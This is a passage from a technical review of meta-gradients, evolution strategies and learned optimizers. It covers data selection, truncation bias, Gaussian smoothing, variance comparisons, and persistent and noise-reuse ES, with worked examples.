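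The smooth routine reached 92.4 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, compared with 92.8 per cent for the usual routine. The change is worthwhile if meta-gradients then find improvements of more than 0.4 points. It is less clear how much performance a smooth routine would lose in a large language model, where designers have already tuned the training routine heavily.

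### Choosing data and learning rates

The clearest successes for meta-gradients are in data selection. In the DataComp competition, the training code is fixed and entrants choose which image–caption pairs to train on, from a pool of 12.8 million in the small version. Engstrom and colleagues started from an initial selection and computed the meta-gradient with respect to how many times each pair appears. At each step, they used only its sign to raise or lower the counts of a random fraction of the pairs by one, which kept the counts whole numbers. Training on the whole pool scored 0.13, the best earlier selection method scored 0.18, and meta-gradient selection scored 0.22.

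They also chose training data for Gemma-2B, a small open language model from Google, from a mixture of public instruction-following datasets. Training on the selected data rather than all of it improved accuracy modestly, by 1.5 points on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and by 1.3 points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. LESS, an earlier method that picks examples whose gradients resemble those of the target task, gained nothing on BBH and 0.5 points on MMLU.

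Starting from a poor learning-rate schedule for a CIFAR-10 network, meta-gradient descent found one about as good as the best from a grid search over standard schedules. Meta-gradients should have more of an advantage as the number of settings grows. A schedule with ten adjustable points and five candidate values for each has almost ten million combinations, so grid searches are limited to simple shapes with a few adjustable numbers, while a meta-gradient covers all ten points at once. A small image classifier that trains in minutes does not test this advantage, because a grid search on it takes little compute.

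### How much of the run to differentiate

Exact meta-gradients through whole training runs still require a lot of compute. Updating the settings 100 times, with five training runs per update, takes the compute of 500 runs plus the backward passes. Several papers from 2026 have therefore returned to truncation, and they reach different conclusions about how much truncation is acceptable.

In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) cut the training run into long segments, each typically 5 to 10 per cent of the run. Within each segment they compute the exact meta-gradient of the target, measured at the segment's end, then update the settings and start the next segment. With 10 segments, one training run gives 10 updates instead of one. They tested this on reward models, which learn from human comparisons to score a chatbot's answers. The training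 data were about 155,000 comparisons by the public, and the target was a smaller set of science, mathematics and coding questions with more reliable labels. Learning a weight for each training example reduced the loss on unseen target questions to 0.578, 15 per cent below the loss without weights. The best method that only discarded examples reached 0.619. However, learning the weights took at least four full passes through training before it gave the best loss for its compute.

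Very short segments did significantly worse. Driss and colleagues suggest that this may explain some earlier failures of learned data weights, because many earlier methods differentiated through a single step. With plain gradient descent at learning rate η, one step changes the model's weights by −η·Σ ωᵢgᵢ, where ωᵢ is the weight on example i and gᵢ is its gradient. The slope of the target Φ with respect to ωᵢ is then −η·(∇Φ · gᵢ), which measures only whether the example pushes the model in a helpful direction at that step and misses every effect on later steps.

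Single-step methods remain in use because they need only a little extra computation per training step. *MetaOPD* (2026) trains a student model to imitate a teacher and uses a small network to set how much each token (a word or piece of a word) counts. It trains the small network by making one trial update of the student and differentiating the student's validation loss through that update.

Thrush, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target*, found that shortening the unroll did less harm. They trained a language model to write synthetic training texts, using each text's meta-gradient as its reward. In one test, the goal was to write texts that, when used to train GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, would produce an image of the number 67 in the signs of its weight changes. They compared meta-gradients through 96, 8 and 1 training steps. More steps gave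 more stable results, but the number of steps was only weakly linked to performance. Only the 96-step version produced a perfect image, and it needed a second attempt with a different sample of prompts.

The choice of optimiser mattered more. With Adam, even single-step meta-gradients carried some useful signal, whereas plain gradient descent failed even after a search over up to 14 learning rates. The proof that these rewards approximate the ideal gradient assumes plain gradient descent, so it does not cover the results with Adam. The test runs were only 96 steps long, so a single step was about 1 per cent of the run. In longer training, a single step is a smaller share, which probably partly explains why Driss and colleagues saw a larger penalty.

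Another way to save compute is to learn the settings on a small model. Driss and colleagues learned data weights with a model of 0.5 billion parameters, then used the same weights to train models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion, which needed no meta-gradients of their own. Each larger model beat the same model trained without the weights. The researchers then replaced the individual weights with a simple rule that computes a weight from an example's text, and the rule also helped on examples that were not used in the search.

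Meta-gradients still require a target with a slope, and many of the scores that developers care about have none. Driss and colleagues wanted their reward model to rank chatbots in the same order as human voters. Because a rank changes only in jumps, they replaced it with a smooth stand-in. Each chatbot's rank became 1 plus a sum of terms, one per competitor, that rise gradually from 0 to 1 as the competitor overtakes it. Training the reward model directly on this stand-in gave a rank correlation with human voters of only 0.325 (1 is perfect agreement), compared with 0.541 for ordinary training. Ordinary training with data weights chosen to improve the stand-in gave 0.625. On nine other groups of unseen chatbots, the weights raised the median correlation of ordinary training from 0.83 to 0.95. The stand-in was too crude to train on directly but still useful for choosing data, and the researchers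 could check the result against the true ranking because that step needs no gradient.

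## Replacing the gradient with smoothed random search

Driss and colleagues designed their smooth stand-in for a ranking by hand. Random search supplies a smooth stand-in for almost any objective automatically. Instead of scoring one setting of the parameters θ, it scores a cloud of settings around θ and averages the results:

L_σ(θ) = average of L(θ + σu)

Here L is the original objective and u is a list of n independent standard normal random numbers, one per parameter. The smoothing width σ sets how far the sampled points spread. The average L_σ, called the Gaussian-smoothed objective, turns jumps into ramps and flattens narrow wiggles, so it has a gradient even where L has none.

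### A gradient from scores alone

Computing the gradient of L_σ does not require any slopes of L. Moving θ does not change the score L(y) of any particular setting y. It only changes how likely the cloud is to include y. The bell curve around θ is proportional to exp(−|y − θ|²/2σ²), and its derivative with respect to θ is the curve itself times (y − θ)/σ². Since y = θ + σu, that factor equals u/σ, which gives

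∇L_σ(θ) = average of L(θ + σu) · u/σ

The numbers in u average to zero, so subtracting a fixed amount from every score leaves the result unchanged. Averaging the formula with its mirror image, in which −u replaces u, gives a version that uses pairs of opposite perturbations:

∇L_σ(θ) = average of [L(θ + σu) − L(θ − σu)] · u/(2σ)

Nesterov (2011), in *Random gradient-free minimization of convex functions*, derives these forms and uses the ones with differences because, if L has no jumps, their samples stay bounded as σ shrinks, unlike a single raw score divided by σ.

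The formula works on the step function, where backpropagation fails. If θ sits exactly on the threshold, one copy in each pair scores 1 and the other 0, so the pair gives |u|/(2σ). This averages about 0.4/σ, the correct slope of the blurred ramp. The same derivation works for any random choice whose probabilities change smoothly with the parameters, including discrete choices.

### The algorithm

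Evolution strategies (ES) turn the paired formula into an optimiser:

1. Draw N random lists u, one for each pair.
2. Score θ + σu and θ − σu for each pair, using the same random seed or the same batch of data for both.
3. Optionally, replace the raw scores with their ranks.
4. Multiply each pair's difference in scores by u/(2σ) and average over the pairs.
5. Move θ along this average to raise the objective, or against it to lower it, and repeat.

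For y = ln(a) + a·b − sin(b) at a = 2 and b = 5, the exact gradient is (5.5, 1.716). Take σ = 0.1 and u = (0.5, −1). The two copies, (a, b) ± σu, are (2.05, 4.9) and (1.95, 5.1), with y values of 11.745 and 11.539. Their difference divided by 2σ is 1.033, so the pair's estimate of the gradient is (0.517, −1.033). The slope of 1.033 along u is accurate, but the estimate of the full gradient is poor and has the wrong sign for b. Recovering the gradient requires averaging such estimates over many directions.

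Pairs cancel any amount that the scores share. Without pairs, each score needs a baseline subtracted before it is multiplied by u/σ. If all copies score about 1,000 and differ by 1 or 2, the shared 1,000 only adds noise. A good baseline for each copy is the average score of the other copies, and leaving out the copy's own score keeps the estimate unbiased.

Ranking replaces the scores with evenly spaced numbers, for example from −0.5 for the worst copy to 0.5 for the best. Scores of 3, 5, 6 and 1,000 become −0.5, −0.17, 0.17 and 0.5, so one extreme score cannot dominate the update. However, the update no longer follows the gradient of the average score. If the 1,000 was a real but rare success, ranking discards most of the information about its size.

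### Why the variance stays bounded

Backpropagation can also estimate the gradient of L_σ, by averaging the exact slopes ∇L(θ + σu) at the random settings. The variance of this pathwise estimate depends on how steep L is, so it has no fixed limit even when all scores lie between 0 and 1. The variance of the score-function estimate depends on how widely the scores can differ. If they all lie between 0 and 1, half the difference between two of them is at most 0.5, so the variance of one pair's estimate, summed over the n parameters, is at most 0.25·n/σ². With 100 parameters and σ = 0.1, this limit is 2,500, whether the simulation behind the score runs for 10 steps or 10,000.

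For Metz and colleagues' rippled bowl, 0.1·sin(wx/π) + (x/10)² + 0.1, with σ = 0.3, simple formulas give both variances at x = 0. Let k = w/π and a = σk. A pathwise sample is then 0.1k·cos(au) + σu/50, and its variance is

0.01k² · (1 − e^(−a²))²/2 + σ²/2500

The bowl and the constant cancel in a pair, which leaves 0.1·sin(au)·u/σ, with variance

(0.01/σ²) · { [1 − (1 − 4a²)e^(−2a²)]/2 − a²e^(−a²) }

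| Frequency w | Pathwise variance, one sample (own calculation) | Score-function variance, one pair (own calculation) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000036 | 0.0020 |
| 10 | 0.018 | 0.039 |
| 100 | 5.1 | 0.056 |

The pathwise and paired variances are equal at about w = 11.6, where the ripple repeats every 1.7 units, or 5.7 times σ. For slower ripples the pathwise variance is lower, by a factor of 55 at w = 1. For faster ripples it grows with the square of w, while the paired variance levels off at 0.056.

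At w = 100, estimating the bowl's slope at x = 5 to within 0.02 takes about 80 pairs, compared with about 12,700 pathwise samples. Pairing also reduces variance. At w = 1, two unpaired scores without a baseline give a variance of 0.060, 30 times that of a pair, mostly because u/σ multiplies the constant 0.1 in the objective.

In *PIPPS*, Parmas, Rasmussen and colleagues (2018) found the same pattern on a control task in which a cart moves back and forth to swing up a pendulum and balance it. Their method learns a model of the cart from a few real trials, then improves the controller on simulated runs of the model. The score-function estimate uses the spread in predicted states caused by the model's random noise at each step, instead of perturbing the parameters. As they shifted the controller's parameters along one direction, the variance of the pathwise gradient abruptly increased about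 400,000-fold. An accurate pathwise estimate there would have needed around 400 million simulated runs, while their score-function estimates needed a few hundred.

Another estimate of the slope, made by moving the parameters far enough that the tiny wiggles didn't matter, agreed with the score-function result. The underlying objective was therefore smooth, as it was for the four-legged robot.

### The cost grows with the number of parameters

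Each pair measures the slope in a single random direction, so the estimate gets worse as the number of parameters rises. *Low-Variance Gradient Estimation in Unrolled Computation Graphs with ES-Single* (Vicol, Kolter and Swersky, 2023) proves that, for quadratic objectives with n parameters, the total variance of one pair's estimate is (n + 1) times the squared length of the gradient. Averaging N pairs gives a typical error of √((n + 1)/N) times the gradient's length, which is about 3.2 times for 1,000 parameters and 100 pairs.

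Such an estimate is still useful because its errors average out over many small steps. On a perfectly round bowl, the best step size with one pair per step is 1/(n + 2) of that for exact gradient descent, and each step reduces the squared distance to the bottom by a fraction 1/(n + 2) on average. With 1,000 parameters, halving that squared distance takes about 700 pairs, or 1,400 runs. Nudging each parameter in turn would give nearly the exact gradient in 1,001 runs, and one step would then reach the bottom. Random directions therefore don't save runs when all parameters matter equally, but they smooth the objective and can make some progress after any number of runs.

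General theory gives the same factor. In *Random Gradient-Free Minimization of Convex Functions*, the journal version of Nesterov's paper, Nesterov and Spokoiny (2017) prove that random search usually needs at most n times more iterations than standard gradient methods. Their theorem covers convex objectives, which have no separate valleys to get stuck in.

Duchi, Jordan and colleagues (2013), in *Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization*, studied convex objectives that are averages over random data. With two scores per random draw, the error after a given number of iterations is about √n times larger than with gradients. Because the error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of iterations, reaching the same accuracy takes about n times as many. They also prove that no method limited to such pairs of scores can do better in the worst case, except by constant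 and sometimes logarithmic factors. *Complexity Guarantees for Zeroth-order Methods via Exponentially-shifted Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) improves the dependence on n for one kind of estimate. Refinements like this can tighten an analysis, but they cannot remove the factor of n from the worst case.

Both scores in a pair must use the same random draw, such as the same batch of data. If only one score is available per draw, the known guarantees are much weaker. An early algorithm for that setting had an error bound proportional to n¹⁶.

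Few real objectives are as hard as the worst case, because most directions in parameter space hardly matter. Suppose the objective is a bowl with curvature h₁ in one direction, h₂ in the next, and so on, and the largest curvature is h_max. Repeating the calculation for the round bowl gives a slowdown, compared with gradient descent, of

(h₁ + h₂ + … + h_n)/h_max + 2

If all curvatures are equal, the slowdown is n + 2. If 10 directions have curvature 1 and a million others have curvature one millionth, the curvatures sum to 11 and the slowdown is only 13. The random perturbations still move the million other parameters, but this barely changes the score. The first term of the formula, often called the effective dimension, is roughly the number of directions that substantially affect the score.

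A language model that is already trained may need to change in only a few directions to get better at a task. This helps explain why some researchers have been able to tune all of a model's weights with ES using only about a hundred perturbations per update, as Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) report in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*. They found that training a language model from scratch required far larger populations, so the low effective dimension in fine-tuning does not carry over to training from scratch.

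### Choosing the smoothing width

If σ is too small, the cloud of sampled points is too narrow to average out the ripples. On the rippled bowl at w = 10, smoothing with σ = 0.3 still leaves 63 per cent of the ripple's height. The remaining ripple has slopes of up to 0.20, compared with 0.1 for the bowl at x = 5, so even a perfect estimate of the smoothed gradient leads into a trough. With σ = 1, less than 1 per cent of the ripple remains, and descent can reach within about 0.1 of the bottom. Smoothing multiplies a ripple's height by e^(−2π²σ²/Λ²), where Λ is the distance from one crest to the next. At σ = Λ/2 about 0.7 per cent remains, so half the crest-to-crest distance is a reasonable first guess for σ. Plots of the objective along random directions show roughly how large Λ is.

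A small σ also amplifies noise in the scores. If each score has independent noise with standard deviation s, one pair adds noise with variance s²/(2σ²) to every slope. For s = 1, this variance is 50 at σ = 0.1 and 5,000 at σ = 0.01. Using the same seed for both copies cancels much of this noise in a well-behaved system, but in a chaotic one the two runs soon diverge and little cancels. Parmas and colleagues found that score-function learning got worse when their model's noise was very low. Multiplying the variance of that noise by 100 raised the success rate of their best method from 82 to 96 per cent.

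If σ is too large, the smoothed objective no longer resembles the original. Nesterov shows that the two differ by at most σ²βn/2, where β is the maximum rate at which the gradient changes. The bound grows with n because a typical copy lies about σ√n from the centre of the cloud. With 167,000 weights and σ = 0.02, that distance is about 8, even though no single weight moves much.

The √n also determines how ES behaves on very large models. Sarkar and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of objectives, the ES update approaches the ordinary gradient if σ shrinks faster than 1/√n as models grow. For a billion parameters, 1/√n is about 0.00003. Far below that width, ES mainly estimates the ordinary gradient without backpropagation and smooths very little.

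No choice of σ guarantees an objective without traps. *Gaussian smoothing gradient descent for minimizing functions (GSmoothGD)* (2023) shows that if an objective is bounded and non-convex, its smoothed version is non-convex at every σ, because a convex function that is bounded everywhere must be constant. Increasing σ can still remove the traps along the optimiser's path.

### When the smoothed optimum differs from the original

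Optimising L_σ finds the centre of the best cloud of settings, which may not be the best single setting. Lehman, Chen and colleagues (2017) showed the consequences in *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator*, using simple two-parameter landscapes where higher scores are better.

In one landscape, the score rises to the right, but a series of small peaks interrupts the climb. Finite differences, which measure the slope at a single point, got stuck on the first peak, as did ES with σ = 0.002. ES with σ = 0.048 moved from peak to peak and got stuck on the last one, while ES with σ = 0.16 passed over them all and reached the highest region. In another landscape, a strip with zero score and zero slope lies across the path. ES with σ = 0.18 crossed it because some copies landed on the higher ground beyond. Finite differences also crossed it with momentum, which keeps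 an optimiser moving in its recent direction. When Lehman and colleagues removed the higher ground, finite differences with momentum still ran into the strip, whereas ES stayed where it was.

Smoothing did harm on a landscape shaped like a hill with a small hole at its summit, where the score drops to zero. With σ = 0.16, ES placed the centre of its cloud in the hole because most of the copies then landed on the high ring around it. The centre would have scored zero if used as the final answer. With σ = 0.002, the centre settled on the edge of the hole. Smoothing caused a similar failure on a rising path that gradually narrowed. ES with σ = 0.12 stopped partway because too many copies fell off the sides further along, while finite differences followed the path to the end.

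The preference for broad high regions also appears in larger problems. Lehman and colleagues trained networks of about 167,000 weights to make a simulated humanoid walk, using ES, a genetic algorithm (which keeps and mutates the best copies) and TRPO, a gradient-based reinforcement-learning method. All the networks they compared scored about 6,000. They then added random noise to the weights, with the same σ of 0.02 that ES had used in training. The ES networks retained significantly more of their performance than the others. It remains unclear how often this robustness is valuable in itself. Tolerance of errors in the weights would help when storing them at low precision, but Lehman and colleagues did not test this or whether such networks cope better with changes in the environment.

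Comparing the centre's score with the average score of the copies reveals the problem early. If the centre scores much better than the average, σ is probably too wide for the region, and narrowing it may let the search go further. If the centre scores much worse, as in the hole at the summit, the best copy may be a better answer. Starting with a wide σ and narrowing it during the run often combines the benefits of wide and narrow σ, but the search has to pass the small peaks before σ is narrowed.

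### Combining the two estimates

An engineer who can backpropagate does not have to choose between slopes and scores. If two independent estimates are both unbiased, the weighted average with the lowest variance weights each in proportion to the inverse of its variance. Writing V_P for the pathwise variance and V_S for the score-function variance, the weight on the score-function estimate is

V_P/(V_P + V_S)

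and the variance of the combination is V_P·V_S/(V_P + V_S), which is always below both. On the rippled bowl at w = 10, the weight on the score-function estimate is 0.32 and the variance falls to 0.012, from 0.018 for the better of the two. At w = 100 the weight is 0.99, so the exploding pathwise estimate is almost entirely ignored.

Parmas and colleagues extended this to long computations with a method called total propagation. It combines the pathwise and score gradients at every step of the backward pass, because after 400 chaotic steps the pathwise gradient for a whole run is too noisy to improve an average of the two. At each step it weights the two estimates by their variances across the simulated runs and passes the combination to the step before. It therefore uses pathwise gradients over short stretches, where they are still accurate, and switches to score gradients before the pathwise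 ones explode. Even where the variance of the full pathwise gradient was more than a million times that of the alternatives, using it over short stretches reduced the variance by 10 to 50 per cent for batches of up to 250 runs.

They repeated each learning experiment 100 times. The table gives the share that learned the task.

| Task | Pathwise | Score-function | Total propagation |
|---|---|---|---|
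| Pendulum, one hundredth of standard noise variance | 69% | 57% | 82% |
| Pendulum, standard noise | 74% | 96% | 99% |
| Pendulum, 16 times standard noise variance | 11% | 45% | 40% |
| Balancing a unicycle, low noise | 80% | 47% | 94% |

The combination was best or close to it in every row, while each estimate on its own was far behind in at least one. The combination's results were weaker when the controller could swing the pendulum up from either side. In that task, at standard noise, it succeeded in 48 per cent of experiments, compared with 73 per cent for PILCO, an older method that approximates the spread of predicted states with a single bell curve. Parmas and colleagues suggest that the single curve helps by forcing the controller to commit to one side.

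Inverse-variance weighting is dangerous when the pathwise estimate is biased. For the step function, the measured pathwise variance is zero, so the formula puts all the weight on the pathwise estimate, which is wrong. Contacts in a simulator can cause the same error, especially with small batches. The two averages should therefore agree within their sampling error before being combined.

### Choosing between them

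Only the score-function estimate works for closed simulators and for losses such as accuracy, as Li, Harrison and colleagues, in *Variance-Reduced Gradient Estimation via Noise-Reuse in Online Evolution Strategies*, point out. When both estimates are available, the following procedure decides between them:

1. Fix σ, then estimate the gradient of the smoothed objective both ways, with about 100 samples each, at several parameter settings.
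2. If the two averages disagree by more than their sampling errors, use the score-function estimate, since the pathwise one is probably biased.
3. If they agree, multiply each variance by the computing time per sample and choose the smaller product. If the products are within about a factor of ten, combine the estimates, because below that a weighted average still lowers the variance noticeably.
4. If the better estimate still needs more samples than the budget allows, shorten the computation or reduce the number of parameters.

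We can roughly predict the outcome of the third step by comparing the variances of the two gradient estimates. For a model with n parameters, the estimate from one pair of random-search evaluations has a variance of about n times the squared gradient. The pathwise variance grows like e^(2λT), where λ is the Lyapunov exponent and T the number of steps. If it starts at around the squared gradient, the two variances are equal after about ln(n)/(2λ) steps. With growth of 10 per cent per step, that is 36 steps for 1,000 parameters and 109 for a billion, since the number of steps depends on the logarithm of n. In a chaotic computation, random search therefore becomes less noisy than the pathwise gradient quite early, even for a large model.

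Even after ES overtakes the gradient, it can need too many samples to be practical. With a billion parameters that all matter, either estimate would need about a billion samples at the crossover, so truncation or a smoother system is more realistic. With 1,000 parameters, or an effective dimension of about that size, ES needs about a thousand pairs of runs, however long the computation is. Each pair still has to run to the end before the parameters can be updated. Persistent ES, a variant for long unrolls, removes that delay by updating partway through.

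## Training learned optimizers and learning rules

A learned optimizer is a small neural network that replaces a hand-written rule, such as Adam, for updating another network's weights. Training one means optimising through whole training runs, which is difficult because each run takes a lot of computation, small changes to the optimizer can lead to very different trained networks, and gradients backpropagated through thousands of steps tend to explode. Most researchers in this area have therefore replaced backpropagation with versions of evolution strategies (ES), though one of the most prominent results, in reinforcement learning, came from meta-gradients.

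### Two nested loops

In the inner loop, the learned optimizer trains an ordinary network. At every step, it receives some numbers about each weight and uses them to compute a change to that weight. *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (Huang, Thérien and colleagues, 2026) starts from a standard design with 39 such numbers, including the gradient, the weight's current value, running averages of past gradients and a measure of how many steps have passed. The optimizer outputs a direction d and a size m, and the weight changes by −0.001·d·e^(0.001·m). The optimizer is itself a small network that handles each weight separately, so its roughly 2,400 parameters can train a network of any size.

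The outer loop trains the optimizer's parameters, θ, to minimize an objective called the meta-loss, which is usually the average loss over an inner training run. Evaluating the meta-loss once takes one complete inner run. Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018) point out in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization* that a gradient-based outer loop can need thousands of updates, so it takes thousands of times as much computing as the inner training. To reduce the computation, researchers shorten the inner runs, shrink the inner networks or update θ partway through a run.

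### Long inner runs make the meta-loss jagged

*Understanding and correcting pathologies in the training of learned optimizers* (Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the problem with a single weight w and the loss (w − 4)(w − 3)w². This loss has a minimum of 0 at w = 0 and a deeper one of about −3.1 near w = 3.57, with a hump between them. The inner loop starts at w = −1.2 and uses gradient descent with momentum, and the only outer parameter is the amount of momentum. With little momentum, w stops at the first minimum. With more, it crosses the hump and settles in the second. With more still, it swings back and forth before settling in one or the other.

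After a few inner steps, the loss varies smoothly with the momentum. After many steps, w has nearly settled, so the loss is close to either 0 or −3.1. The final loss is then a nearly flat function of the momentum, broken by near-vertical jumps. Backpropagation gives slopes close to zero on the flat stretches and very large slopes at the jumps, and neither helps to choose the momentum.

Small networks behave similarly. Metz and colleagues trained one with Adam for 40 steps at 100 learning rates between 0.1469 and 0.1484, a range of 1 per cent, and kept every source of randomness fixed. The runs stayed close together at first, then separated and produced very different networks. Metz and colleagues also plotted the meta-loss of a learned optimizer along the direction of its gradient, and the curve became more jagged as the inner run got longer. The meta-loss is smooth along many random directions,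 but an outer loop that follows the gradient moves along a jagged one.

To smooth the meta-loss, Metz and colleagues averaged it over random changes of θ with σ = 0.1 and estimated the gradient of the average both by backpropagation and by ES. Early in meta-training, the variance of the backpropagation estimate was about 100,000 times smaller than that of the ES estimate. By the end it was about 10²⁰ times larger, while the ES variance had stayed level. They combined the two estimates with inverse-variance weights, as Parmas and colleagues had done for control tasks, so the combined estimate relied mainly on backpropagation early in meta-training and on ES later. The resulting optimizer, with about 1,000 parameters, trained a small image classifier faster in wall-clock time than well-tuned hand-written optimizers. The result is narrow because they had meta-trained the optimizer for that type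 of network.

Engstrom and colleagues got usable meta-gradients by choosing a smooth training routine in advance. This is harder to do with learned optimizers and learning rules, because the outer loop keeps changing the routine.

### Short-horizon bias

Shortening the inner training runs is the easiest way to avoid a jagged meta-loss. Wu and colleagues showed that shorter runs systematically produce optimizers whose learning rates are too small for longer runs.

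To see why, suppose a loss has two weights, with curvature 1 in the first and 0.01 in the second. Each batch of data shifts the first weight's apparent optimum by a random amount with standard deviation 1. The first weight starts 1 away from its true optimum and the second starts 10 away, so each contributes 0.5 to the avoidable loss.

One schedule sets each learning rate to minimise the loss after the next step. The rate starts at about 1/2 and falls to about 1/3, then 1/4, because smaller steps average out the noise in the first weight. After 10 steps the avoidable loss is about 0.53, compared with 0.91 if the learning rate stays at 1, so the falling schedule looks better in 10-step runs. But its steps soon become too small to move the second weight much, and after 250 steps the avoidable loss is still about 0.43. Keeping the learning rate at 1 for 240 steps and lowering it over the last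 10 brings the avoidable loss to about 0.05.

Wu and colleagues found the same effect with 1,000 weights when they adjusted both the learning rate and the momentum. After 250 steps, the loss was 63.86 with the schedule chosen by looking one step ahead, 42.19 with the best constant settings, and 4.25 with a schedule optimised for all 250 steps. The bias needs both noise and uneven curvature. Without noise, looking one step ahead gave the best result in their experiment. They also proved that looking one step ahead is the best policy for plain gradient descent when all directions have the same curvature and noise. They therefore suggest that large batches, or optimizers that even out the curvature, might make short horizons safe.

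Real networks have both noise and uneven curvature. Wu and colleagues trained a network to recognise handwritten digits with a learning rate of α₀/(1 + t/5000)^β at step t, and chose α₀ and β to minimise the loss after 100, 1,000, 5,000 or 20,000 steps. The chosen β, which sets how fast the learning rate falls, differed more than 100-fold between the shortest and longest horizons. They then ran all the schedules for 20,000 steps. The one chosen for 100 steps ended with a training loss more than 1,000 times higher than the one chosen for 20,000. The gaps in classification error were smaller, but the 100-step schedule still left the network far from fully trained.

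The network in a learned optimizer can encode a schedule implicitly, especially if its inputs include the step number. The optimizer can therefore acquire the same bias, but it has no explicit schedule that a user could inspect and correct.

Cutting a long run into segments also biases the gradient, even though the inner training continues from one segment to the next. Metz and colleagues tuned Adam's learning rate on inner runs of 10,000 steps, starting from 0.001, which was close to the best value. When they backpropagated through short segments, the learning rate fell and the meta-loss rose. Summing the gradients from all the segments did not help, because the sum tended to point opposite to the true gradient.

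### Persistent evolution strategies

Splitting the run into segments also biases ES. In truncated ES, all perturbed copies of the optimizer start each segment from the same inner-network state, so the scores never include a perturbation's effect on later segments. Scoring each perturbation over the full run removes this bias but allows only one update of θ per run.

Vicol, Metz and Sohl-Dickstein (2021), in *Unbiased Gradient Estimation in Unrolled Computation Graphs with Persistent Evolution Strategies*, found a way to update after every segment without the bias. Their derivation has four steps:

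1. Give each of the M segments its own copy of the parameters, θ₁ to θ_M, all equal to θ. Changing θ changes every copy, so the gradient with respect to θ is the sum of the gradients with respect to the copies.
2. Perturb each copy independently, so that segment t runs with θ + σuₜ. By the ES formula, the gradient with respect to copy t is the average of L·uₜ/σ, where L is the loss of the whole run.
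3. Add these up. The full gradient is the average of L·(u₁ + u₂ + … + u_M)/σ.
4. Split L into the losses of the segments, L₁ + L₂ + … + L_M. The loss of a segment cannot depend on perturbations drawn after it, so those products average to zero and drop out.

This leaves

gradient = average of Σ Lₜ · (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₜ)/σ, summed over t = 1 to M

Everything in segment t's term is known by the end of that segment, so the outer loop can update θ immediately. Each perturbed run keeps its own inner network from one segment to the next, along with a running sum of its perturbations. In each segment, the method draws a new perturbation, adds it to the sum, runs the segment and multiplies the segment's loss by the sum. Pairs of opposite perturbations reduce the noise, as in ordinary ES. At the end of the inner run, the method resets the networks and the sums.

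A run with two segments and a single parameter θ shows what the running sum does. Call the parameter's values in the two segments θ₁ and θ₂, and suppose the loss is θ₁ in the first segment and θ₂ − 3θ₁ in the second. Raising θ by 1 in either segment adds 1 to that segment's loss, but raising it in the first also lowers the second segment's loss by 3. The true slope is 1 + 1 − 3 = −1, so θ should go up.

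Truncated ES gives a gradient estimate with the wrong sign. In the first segment, a pair's estimate is u₁·u₁, which averages 1. In the second segment, both members of the pair start from the same state, so the −3θ₁ term is the same for both and cancels. This leaves u₂·u₂, which also averages 1, so the total averages +2.

In persistent ES, each member carries its own state forward, so the second segment's difference in loss is u₂ − 3u₁. Multiplying it by the running sum, u₁ + u₂, gives u₂² − 3u₁² − 2u₁u₂. The last term averages zero, so this averages −2. Adding the 1 from the first segment gives −1, the correct slope. The running sum is also necessary, because weighting by u₂ alone would again make the second segment average +1.

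### When the variance grows

The running sum also adds noise. After t segments it contains t independent random draws, so its typical size grows like √t. If the loss in a late segment depends mostly on recent perturbations, the older draws in the sum that weights that loss add little but noise.

Two papers in 2023 independently proposed the same solution of drawing one perturbation at the start of the inner run and keeping it until the end. Vicol and colleagues call it ES-Single, and Li and colleagues call it noise-reuse ES. The method multiplies each segment's loss by that perturbation, with no running sum. The segments' estimates add up to exactly the full-run ES estimate, but the outer loop can use each one as soon as its segment finishes.

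The table compares the methods on the two-segment example, where the true slope is −1.

| Method | Perturbation in segment 2 | Weight on the loss of segment 2 | Average estimate (own calculation) | Variance of one pair (own calculation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truncated ES | New, from a shared state | u₂ | +2 | 4 |
| Persistent ES | New, from each run's own state | u₁ + u₂ | −1 | 14 |
| ES-Single or noise reuse | Same as in segment 1 | u₁ | −1 | 2 |

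Persistent ES can also be less noisy than reusing one perturbation across segments. If the second loss is just θ₂, so that nothing carries over between segments, the variance of Persistent ES is 5, compared with 8 for a reused perturbation. Reusing the perturbation makes the errors of the two segments rise and fall together, whereas errors from independent perturbations partly average out.

Vicol and colleagues measured the variance of persistent ES on small recurrent networks, using a text of 10,000 characters cut into more and more segments. The variance fell slightly at first, then rose in proportion to the number of segments. The ES-Single paper repeated the measurement on 1,000 characters. The variance of ES-Single stayed constant, and persistent ES had slightly lower variance only at around 10 to 100 segments.

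Li and colleagues proved that redrawing the perturbation at regular intervals never gives lower variance than keeping one for the whole run. They explain that fresh perturbations measure the effect of θ in each stretch of the run separately, which adds randomness to obtain information that goes unused. The proof assumes updates after every step, but they show that it extends to longer segments. It also assumes that each worker reports on one segment from a random point in the run, so errors in different segments of the same run don't add up. The result therefore doesn't contradict the small advantage for persistent ES when one run supplies all the segments. In practice, workers can start at staggered points, which favours noise reuse.

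None of these methods removes the error from changing θ during a run. By the tenth segment, the state of the inner network reflects nine older versions of the optimizer. Small outer steps keep this error small but slow the outer loop. When the inner computation is differentiable, persistent ES can also use a backward pass through the latest segment, which cut its variance by a factor of 10 to 100 in tests by Vicol and colleagues.

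Persistent ES found good values of the initial learning rate and decay for the same type of digit-recognition schedule that Wu and colleagues had used, with inner runs of 5,000 steps and segments of 10 or 100. Truncated ES settled on poor values. Persistent ES also worked when the objective was validation accuracy, which has no useful gradient. For a learned optimizer on runs of 1,000 steps cut into segments of four, it reached lower losses than truncated ES and gave more consistent results across starting points. Li and colleagues report that noise reuse converged faster still, with maximum speedups over earlier gradient and ES methods of 5 to 60 times, depending on the task.

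### Smaller meta-training budgets

Better estimators did not immediately make learned optimizers practical. VeLO, a general-purpose learned optimizer from 2022, took 4,000 TPU-months to meta-train (a TPU is Google's specialised AI chip). *Celo2* (Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky, 2026) estimates that this was about ten times the compute used to train GPT-3, and reports that VeLO still failed on models with more than 600 million parameters.

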